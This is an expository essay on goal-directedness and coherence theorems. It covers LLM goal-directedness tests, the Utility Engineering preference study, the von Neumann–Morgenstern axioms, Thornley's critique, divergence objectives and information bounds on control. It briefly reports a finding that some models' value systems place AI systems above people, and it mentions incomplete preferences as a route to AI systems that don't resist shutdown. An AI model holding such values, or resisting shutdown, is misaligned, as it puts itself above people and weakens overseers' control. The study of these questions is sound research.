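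*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tests how fully models use their abilities to pursue a goal given in a prompt. The score divides a model's improvement over random behaviour by the improvement that its abilities would allow. If random choices produce a tower 15 centimetres high and the model's abilities would allow one of 18 centimetres, a model that builds one of 17 centimetres scores two thirds.

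Unlike MEG, the new measure separates effort from skill. Suppose the mouse goes the wrong way one time in five only because its sense of smell misleads it that often. In the causal model above, which leaves out smell, its MEG is still 0.19 nats, but the new measure gives it a score of 1, meaning it is fully goal-directed. If its sense of smell were perfect, the same behaviour would score 0.6.

The tasks involved arranging three to five blocks in a simulated world. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Its measurements had random errors, but it could repeat them as often as it liked. In others, it had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the program altered a fifth of its actions at random and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. To estimate a model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested the component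 skills separately, then simulated how well a model with those skills could do on the whole task.

No model was fully goal-directed on the tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter hurt. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score reflects something stable about them.

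A model with a low score may still have goals. Its developers may have trained it to finish quickly or write briefly, and a utility function that subtracted a little for each measurement could predict the same behaviour. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. They ran the tests in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested.

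Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that nobody had put in the prompt. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which outcome it preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

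They then fitted a utility model in which each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. The predicted probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

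The fit improved as the language models grew. Larger models were more decisive, and the chance of a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, fell below 1% in the largest. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and report that some of these value systems place AI systems above people.

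By Dennett's standard, this supports describing the models' answers with utilities. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and the utility model has only 1,000 parameters, so it can predict answers to questions it was not fitted to. But the answers concern imaginary situations, and a model that gives them consistently may not act on them when given a task.

The sizes of the fitted utilities also may not show how strong a model's preferences are. They depend on how consistently the model chooses, as in Ortega and Braun's axioms, and a model can choose a slightly preferred outcome as consistently as a strongly preferred one. Expected utility requires the utilities to predict choices between lotteries as well, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a separate property. A model could rank any number of guaranteed outcomes without cycles and still choose between lotteries in ways its utilities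 don't predict.

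## What coherence theorems require and which accounts satisfy them

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found conditions under which a utility function fits an agent's choices between lotteries as well as its ranking of guaranteed outcomes. Many writers on decision theory and AI go further and claim that an agent that breaks these conditions will throw away something it values. If they are right, that counts against any information-theoretic rule that breaks the conditions; otherwise, such a rule may just be a different way of choosing.

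### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Write $L\succeq M$ when an agent likes lottery $L$ at least as much as lottery $M$, and $L\succ M$ when it strictly prefers $L$. The mixture $pL+(1-p)N$ gives $L$ with probability $p$ and $N$ otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $L\succeq M$ or $M\succeq L$, or both.
- Transitivity: if $L\succeq M$ and $M\succeq N$, then $L\succeq N$.
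- Continuity: if $L\succ M\succ N$, then some mixture of $L$ and $N$ is better than $M$, and some other mixture of them is worse than $M$.
- Independence: if $L\succ M$, then $pL+(1-p)N\succ pM+(1-p)N$ for every $N$ and every $p$ between 0 and 1. Given the other axioms, ties also survive mixing.

As Levine states the result for a finite set of outcomes, any preferences that satisfy the axioms have a utility function $u$ such that

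$$L\succeq M\iff\sum_x L(x)\,u(x)\ge\sum_x M(x)\,u(x),$$

and $u$ is unique apart from its scale and zero point.

The proof constructs $u$ from gambles between the best and worst outcomes. In the umbrella example, the best outcome is staying dry without carrying an umbrella, and the worst is getting wet. By continuity, some gamble between the two is as good as staying dry with an umbrella. If that gamble gives the best outcome with probability one half, staying dry with an umbrella has a utility of one half on a scale from 0 to 1. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble without changing the lottery's rank. This reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the probability of the best outcome equals the lottery's expected utility.

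### Arguments from avoidable loss

This representation theorem describes the preferences of anyone who satisfies the axioms. It does not address losses or give a reason to satisfy the axioms. Other arguments are meant to provide that reason.

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each improvement, a trader can move it from C to B to A and back to C, leaving it three pennies poorer. Levine suggests that competition may therefore select for agents that behave as if they maximised some objective.

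A Dutch book does the same with beliefs. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5 will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth \$1 if it rains and 50 cents for one worth \$1 if it doesn't. They spend \$1.10 on the two tickets and get back \$1 whether or not it rains.

The complete class theorem, from statistics, compares policies across every possible state of the world. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Suppose the walker can also wear one of two raincoats.

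| Choice | Utility in rain | Utility in dry weather |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | 10 |
| Wear the thin raincoat | 2 | 6 |
| Wear the good raincoat | 3 | 8 |

Tossing a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella gives average utilities of 2.5 and 7.5, which beat the thin raincoat in both kinds of weather. The thin raincoat is therefore never the best choice, whatever the probability of rain. No combination of the other options dominates the good raincoat, and it is the best choice when the probability of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6. More generally, the theorem shows that with finitely many states and options, every undominated policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states.

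### Thornley's critique

Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses coherence theorems, which it calls "a very large family", to explain why agents should maximise expected utility. In reply, Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that none of them proves the claim they are cited for, that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch books constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern domination, but it assumes a table of utilities, which an agent has only if its preferences are already complete and transitive.

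Thornley focuses on completeness. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent between the two, they would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. Thornley calls this lack of preference a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out. Having to choose does not show that people lack such gaps, because they may choose arbitrarily.

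One money pump seems to exploit gaps in an agent's preferences. The owner of the egg and the dollar may swap them for the album, since neither is better, and may then swap the album for the egg alone for the same reason. The owner has now lost a dollar, though no preference forced either swap. Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, the owner then refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. If the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can predict its own later choices, the rule protects it from every pump of this type and never makes it act against a preference.

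In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms. Thornley points out that these arguments rest on assumptions about how agents behave, so their conclusions are not theorems. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness.

### Replies to Thornley

One commenter tried to supplement the complete class theorem with money pumps for the missing axioms. The first argument was that preferences must be transitive because a trader could exploit cycles. The second was that wherever the agent had no preference, the trader could swap the options in whichever direction helped to finish a cycle. Thornley's rule blocks the second argument. He also answered that the first rules out only cycles, and an agent can violate transitivity without having any. For example, it might prefer A to B and B to C but have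 a preferential gap between A and C.

Another commenter found a money pump for a similar case, in which the agent is indifferent between A and C. The agent pays \$1 to move from C to B and \$1 to move from B to A, then accepts \$1 to return to C, and ends up a dollar poorer. Thornley conceded that the pump works in this case, but not in the case with a gap, where an agent that foresees the trades can avoid the loss.

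A third objection was to the title. The commenter argued that Arrow's theorem on voting also has assumptions, yet nobody concludes that there are no impossibility theorems about voting. This is a fair complaint about the word "no", since the theorems Thornley discusses are relevant to coherence. But Thornley is right that the conclusion claimed for them needs a premise they do not supply.

The rule depends on foresight. In a discussion of *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up to Thornley's post, a commenter imagined someone who turns down a first suitor, finds every later one worse, and stays single because of the rule. Thornley can blame the result on ignorance rather than incomplete preferences, but real agents often don't know what offers will come.

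The follow-up itself states the advertised claim as a precise conjecture about games and refutes it. In the counterexample, a player may either refuse to play or bet by naming a positive whole number. The bet loses if the number matches a hidden one and wins otherwise. Refusing is undominated, because any bet might lose. But no expected-utility maximiser refuses, because however bad losing is, and whatever probabilities the player gives to the hidden number, some numbers are improbable enough that naming one is worth the risk.

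The counterexample needs infinitely many numbers. With ten equally likely numbers, refusing maximises expected utility if losing is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. The counterexample also relies on refusing any chance of a loss, however small, which violates continuity. The post notes that the complete class theorem establishes the conjecture for games that last one turn, but leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum length.

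Incomplete preferences matter to Thornley partly because they might help designers build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. They are of little help to the information-theoretic rules. If a rule gives every option a score, any two options can be compared and the rankings cannot be circular, so completeness and transitivity hold automatically. Gustafsson's other arguments can therefore be used against such a rule, even though he relies on completeness. Ngo's goal-model is the exception, because an architect who cannot compare two flawed cathedrals has a preferential gap.

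### Independence and the divergence objective

The cross-entropy objective satisfies all four axioms if the target gives every outcome a nonzero probability. The average code length of a mixture is the weighted average of the two options' code lengths, so mixing both options with the same lottery preserves their order. If the target gives an outcome zero probability, that outcome has an infinite code length. The agent would then reject any gamble with the slightest chance of that outcome, which violates continuity.

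The divergence objective, under which the agent picks the lottery closest to its target, violates independence. Take an even target over A and B.

| Lottery | Divergence alone | Divergence when mixed half-and-half with A |
|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| B for certain | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The two lotteries tie, but mixing each of them with A makes the second strictly better. A strict preference can also reverse. If the target gives A a probability of 0.51, A for certain scores 0.97 bits and B for certain scores 1.03, so the agent prefers A. After the mixing, the scores are 0.97 and almost exactly 0, so the agent prefers the mixture of A and B.

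The violation comes from outcomes that the lotteries share. Mixing A with A adds no unpredictability, while mixing B with A adds a full bit. If $N$ has no outcome in common with $L$, the divergence of a mixture is

$$D\big(pL+(1-p)N\big)=p\,D(L)+(1-p)\,D(N)-h(p),$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. When $N$ also has no outcome in common with $M$, the last two terms are the same for both mixtures, and the order of $L$ and $M$ survives. The divergence objective therefore satisfies a restricted form of independence, which covers only mixing with lotteries that lead somewhere else.

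### Paying for another toss

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, shows the agent the result, and tosses again whenever the agent pays a cent. The target is even between A and B however much the agent has paid, and each cent in fees adds 0.1 bits to the code length. Before the first toss, the agent's even lottery matches its target. Once the coin lands on A, A is certain and the divergence is 1 bit. Another toss removes that bit and adds only 0.1, so the agent pays. The next result is just as certain, so it pays again. After ten extra tosses, it is ten cents poorer and has either A or B. It ranks them equally and could have kept the first result for free.

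Unlike the owner of the egg, who was never obliged to make a losing trade, this agent strictly prefers to make each payment. Foresight limits the loss but does not prevent it. Suppose keeping a result ends the game and the machine allows nine extra tosses. An agent that correctly predicts its later choices still pays for all nine, because it prefers fees worth 0.9 bits to the 1 bit it would incur by keeping the first result. Yet before the first toss, it would have preferred a plan to toss once and stop.

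One defence is that the agent should stick to that plan. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. When the losing child asks for another toss, she can reasonably refuse, because both children have had a fair chance. An agent that evaluates whole plans at the outset and keeps to the one it chooses pays no fees.

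But the agent's choices now depend on its history. If two agents hold A and can pay for a coin toss, the one that got A from an earlier toss refuses, and the one that got A without a toss pays. The agent must also remember its plan, and reviewing the plan without regard to the past would bring the problem back. The defence works best where nobody reviews the plan. For example, engineers who train a language model to match a target distribution over answers choose its policy once, and the model cannot pay for a second draw after seeing the first.

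The other defence puts the history into the outcome. "A after a fair toss" and "A without a toss" become different outcomes, and a utility function can assign 1 to the first and 0 to the second. The mother is then an expected-utility maximiser who wants a fair procedure, so she tosses once and stops. The axioms still constrain her. For example, an even chance of holding a fair toss must be worth half as much to her as a guaranteed one.

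However, the divergence objective also ranks a 60:40 coin above a 70:30 one, and this utility function does not reproduce that ranking. To reproduce every such ranking, each outcome would have to include the odds, as in "A, from a coin that gave A a 60% chance". Different lotteries would then never share an outcome, so the independence axiom would not constrain the agent's preferences, as happened when the occupancy agent's outcomes included its own choice probabilities. Redefining outcomes restores coherence only when different lotteries can still lead to the same outcome, and otherwise it just hides the violation of independence.

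### Information costs and curiosity

The information-cost free energy also ranks a mixture above both of its parts, which violates independence. In the two-option example with $\beta=1$, the agent chooses the better option 73% of the time, with an information penalty of 0.11. If it can recognise a bad draw and deliberate again, it is certain to get the better option eventually, after 1.37 attempts on average and with an average total penalty of 0.15. Reaching certainty in one attempt has a penalty of 0.69. The penalty for the same final choice therefore depends on how the agent divides up its deliberation.

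A defender can answer that recognising a bad draw also takes information processing, which this calculation leaves out. Settling this requires stating what the agent has used up after each attempt. "The better option after two attempts" is then an ordinary outcome that many search methods can produce, and including it makes the agent's preferences coherent without making the axioms trivial. But the agent is now an expected-utility maximiser that counts the resources used in search, and the earlier example of random search showed that such an agent doesn't follow the free-energy formula.

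Intrinsic curiosity is easier to defend. Levine calls the information term in expected free energy a preference "of a second kind", which values what the agent learns rather than what happens in the world. Its formula has two parts:

$$I(a)=H\big(P(s\mid a)\big)-\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,H\big(P(s\mid o,a)\big).$$

Information gain is the agent's uncertainty about the hidden state before an observation minus its average uncertainty afterwards. If the agent cannot affect the hidden state, the first term is the same for every action. Information gain is then an expected utility, with the agent's final belief as part of the outcome. The axioms still constrain the agent, because different experiments can lead to the same belief. It must value being 90% sure of something equally whether it got there by one good test or two poor ones.

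Such an agent pays to look at each new coin under a cup, even when nothing else depends on the coin, but it doesn't pay twice to look at the same one. A seller with enough coins could take all its money, but this isn't a money pump. The agent has an unusual taste, and it gets something it values for each payment, like a person who buys a newspaper every day.

When the agent's actions do affect the state, the first part of the formula rewards it for making the state unpredictable. If the agent can also see the state directly, the second part is zero, so the whole bonus is the entropy term that makes the divergence objective violate independence. Whether paying for repeated tosses is then wasteful depends on what the score represents. The payments are wasted if the target describes the desired final outcome, but not if the agent enjoys the surprise that each cent buys.

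### Axioms for entropy-penalised preferences

Economists have found axioms for one family of preferences that includes a KL divergence, also known as relative entropy. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed "multiplier preferences" in 2001 for an agent that has a probability model $q$ of the world but doesn't fully trust it. The agent values an option $f$, which gives utility $u(f(s))$ in state $s$, as if an adversary could change the model at a price:

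$$V(f)=\min_p\Big[\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))+\theta\,KL(p\,\|\,q)\Big]=-\theta\ln\sum_s q(s)\,e^{-u(f(s))/\theta}.$$

A large $\theta$ penalises changes heavily and represents confidence in the model. The last expression is the risk-sensitive value from control as inference, with $\mu=-1/\theta$.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) identifies the axioms behind this formula. It keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity but replaces full independence with weaker conditions. Under one of these conditions, mixing two options with the same guaranteed outcome may reverse the agent's preference between them, but then changing that outcome while keeping the proportions fixed may not. Suppose Ellsberg's box contains unknown proportions of black and white, and let $q$ assign equal probability to each colour, with $\theta=1$ and a utility of 1 for winning.

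| Mixed half-and-half with | Guaranteed 0.39 | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| A guaranteed 0 | 0.195 | 0.219 |
| A guaranteed 1 | 0.695 | 0.719 |

The first mixture reverses the preference, which violates full independence. Changing the guaranteed outcome from 0 to 1 then adds 0.5 to both values, so their order stays the same. Another condition is aversion to uncertainty. Tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on is worth 0.5 to this agent, more than a bet on either colour, because it gives an even chance of winning whatever the box contains. The last distinctive condition is Savage's sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result in some event, changing that shared result cannot reverse the preference between them.

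These axioms don't support the divergence objective. Multiplier preferences obey full independence when the agent knows all the probabilities, as it does in the examples with A and B. Their penalty applies to changes in a model the agent doubts, while the divergence objective rewards unpredictability even when the odds are known. Strzalecki also shows how to measure the parameters from observed choices, so multiplier preferences can be tested. But his result is a representation theorem, so it doesn't establish whether it is wise to distrust a model in this way.

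### The complete class theorem in active inference

In their work on active inference, Friston and his collaborators cite the complete class theorem to support the claim that any behaviour is optimal given some combination of prior beliefs and losses. They use this claim to justify replacing loss functions with prior beliefs, and in psychiatry to describe a patient's choices as the best response to unusual beliefs.

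If the losses are fixed, the claim is too strong, because the walker who wears the thin raincoat is not choosing optimally for any belief about the weather. If the modeller can also choose the losses, the claim is true but doesn't need the theorem. Every choice is optimal for someone who is indifferent to all outcomes, as in McGregor and colleagues' framework.

Even in its correct form, the theorem supports expected utility over expected free energy. The policies it identifies maximise an average of fixed utilities, with no separate reward for information or entropy. The theorem can support writing a preference as a probability, as the cross-entropy objective does, but it does not justify adding the terms that make active inference distinctive.

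### Negentropy in place of money

Wentworth hoped that his translation of utility into code length would lead to purely information-theoretic coherence theorems, with negentropy replacing dollars as the resource. Negentropy is the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum, so 100 blank bits of computer memory contain 100 bits of it. Money is useful in a money pump because more of it is better, other things being equal, and because amounts add up, so an observer can total the losses. Negentropy also adds up across independent systems, and agents with very different goals can use it.

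The agent that pays for new tosses shows what such a theorem might look like. If it records every result, ten extra tosses fill ten bits of blank memory that an agent that accepted the first result would still have. A general theorem would have to prove that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility wastes negentropy in a comparable way.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), which Wentworth co-wrote, does not use money. It examines whether the policy of an agent acting over several steps in a world without chance could be optimal for some assignment of values to the final states. Suppose a robot can move from any room to any other at each step but always stays where it is. If this policy is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good as every other room, because a robot that starts there could have ended in any of them. The same argument applies to every starting room, so all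 the rooms must be equally good.

The general proof uses pairs of situations in which the agent could reach either of the same two later states but chooses differently. If the policy is optimal, the final states that result from those choices must have equal value. According to the theorem, if a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only when they all have the same value. Otherwise, it is also optimal for some unequal values. This result depends on only the final state having value. If the robot could also receive rewards along the way, a reward for staying still would make its policy optimal. The post argues that this answers the complaint that any behaviour maximises some utility function, because coherence concerns utility over particular things, typically far from the decision.

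One critic replied that the theorem shows only which agents an observer can represent as maximisers, not which agents maximise anything internally. The theorem also doesn't resolve Thornley's objection, since it assigns a number to every final state. A robot with preferential gaps between the rooms could stay where it is without losing anything it values. In a world without chance, the cross-entropy and divergence objectives give the same ranking of guaranteed outcomes, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one objective over the other. Its proof fails when the agent is uncertain about the current state, which the post describes as the more interesting and realistic case.

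Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a theorem that does use information as its currency. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), a controller observes something about a system's state $X$, takes an action $C$, and tries to make the next state $X'$ less random. Their bound is

$$H(X)-H(X')\le\Delta H_{\text{blind}}+I(X;C),$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the largest reduction in entropy that any controller could achieve without observing the state, starting from any distribution of states. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), sums this up as a rate of exchange, in which one bit of observation is worth at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

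The proof groups the states by the action the controller takes in them. The action is constant within each group, so the controller does no better there than a blind one would. Averaging over the groups bounds the entropy reduction for someone who already knows the action, and the mutual information accounts for what that person can infer about the state from the action.

*Proof Explained*, an exposition of the theorem, works through a game with strings of five binary digits. If the controller guesses the current string, the string changes to 00000, and otherwise it stays the same. A blind controller can remove at most 1 bit of entropy. Another controller sees the first four digits and always guesses that the last is 1. When all 32 strings are equally likely at the start, this controller reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. An observer who knows only these figures can infer that its actions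 carry at least 1.17 bits of information about the string, although the true amount is 4 bits. Testing the controller only on strings that end in 1 raises the bound to 3 bits. If wrong guesses also scramble the string, the bound reaches 4 bits.

The theorem covers a single step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version "very weak" because it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the bound. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending the one-step result to more general convex costs.

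Low entropy is not a goal in the ordinary sense, because a controller that turns every string into 11111 does as well as one that turns every string into 00000. *Proof Explained* therefore lists a version for expected utility as an open question. Simply replacing entropy with expected utility in the inequality does not work. Suppose that 00000 has utility 1 and every other string has utility 0. A blind controller that guesses 11111, starting from the string 11111, raises utility from 0 to 1, and no controller can gain more, however much it observes. In general, the expected gain in utility is an average over pairs of starting states and actions, so it cannot exceed the gain from the best pair, which a blind controller can achieve if it starts in the right state. The inequality therefore holds without the information term, and success implies nothing about what the controller has observed.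 Entropy avoids this problem because the entropy of a mixture is not the average of the entropies of its parts.

One can get a useful bound by fixing the distribution of starting states. A standard inequality for KL divergence implies that, for every $\beta>0$,

$$I(X;C)\ge\beta\,E[U]-\max_c\,\ln\sum_x P(x)\,e^{\beta U(x,c)},$$

with information measured in nats. If guessing one of 32 equally likely strings is worth 1 and the controller succeeds half the time, the best choice of $\beta$ is about 3.43, and the controller must have at least 1.52 bits of information. Like MEG, the bound doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities, so the bits measure how hard it is to succeed that often by luck, and not how much the agent wants to succeed.

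Harwood and colleagues' result about optimal policies is of the same kind. Their proof swaps the effects of two actions in some state, which turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments, which is why they could calculate the information exactly.

These theorems show that an agent that succeeds at reducing entropy or maximising reward has information about the world. Wentworth's hope requires an argument in the other direction, showing that an agent that wastes no negentropy maximises expected utility. Such an argument would also have to explain why the agent's preferences are complete and rule out the divergence objective even for agents that stick to their plans.
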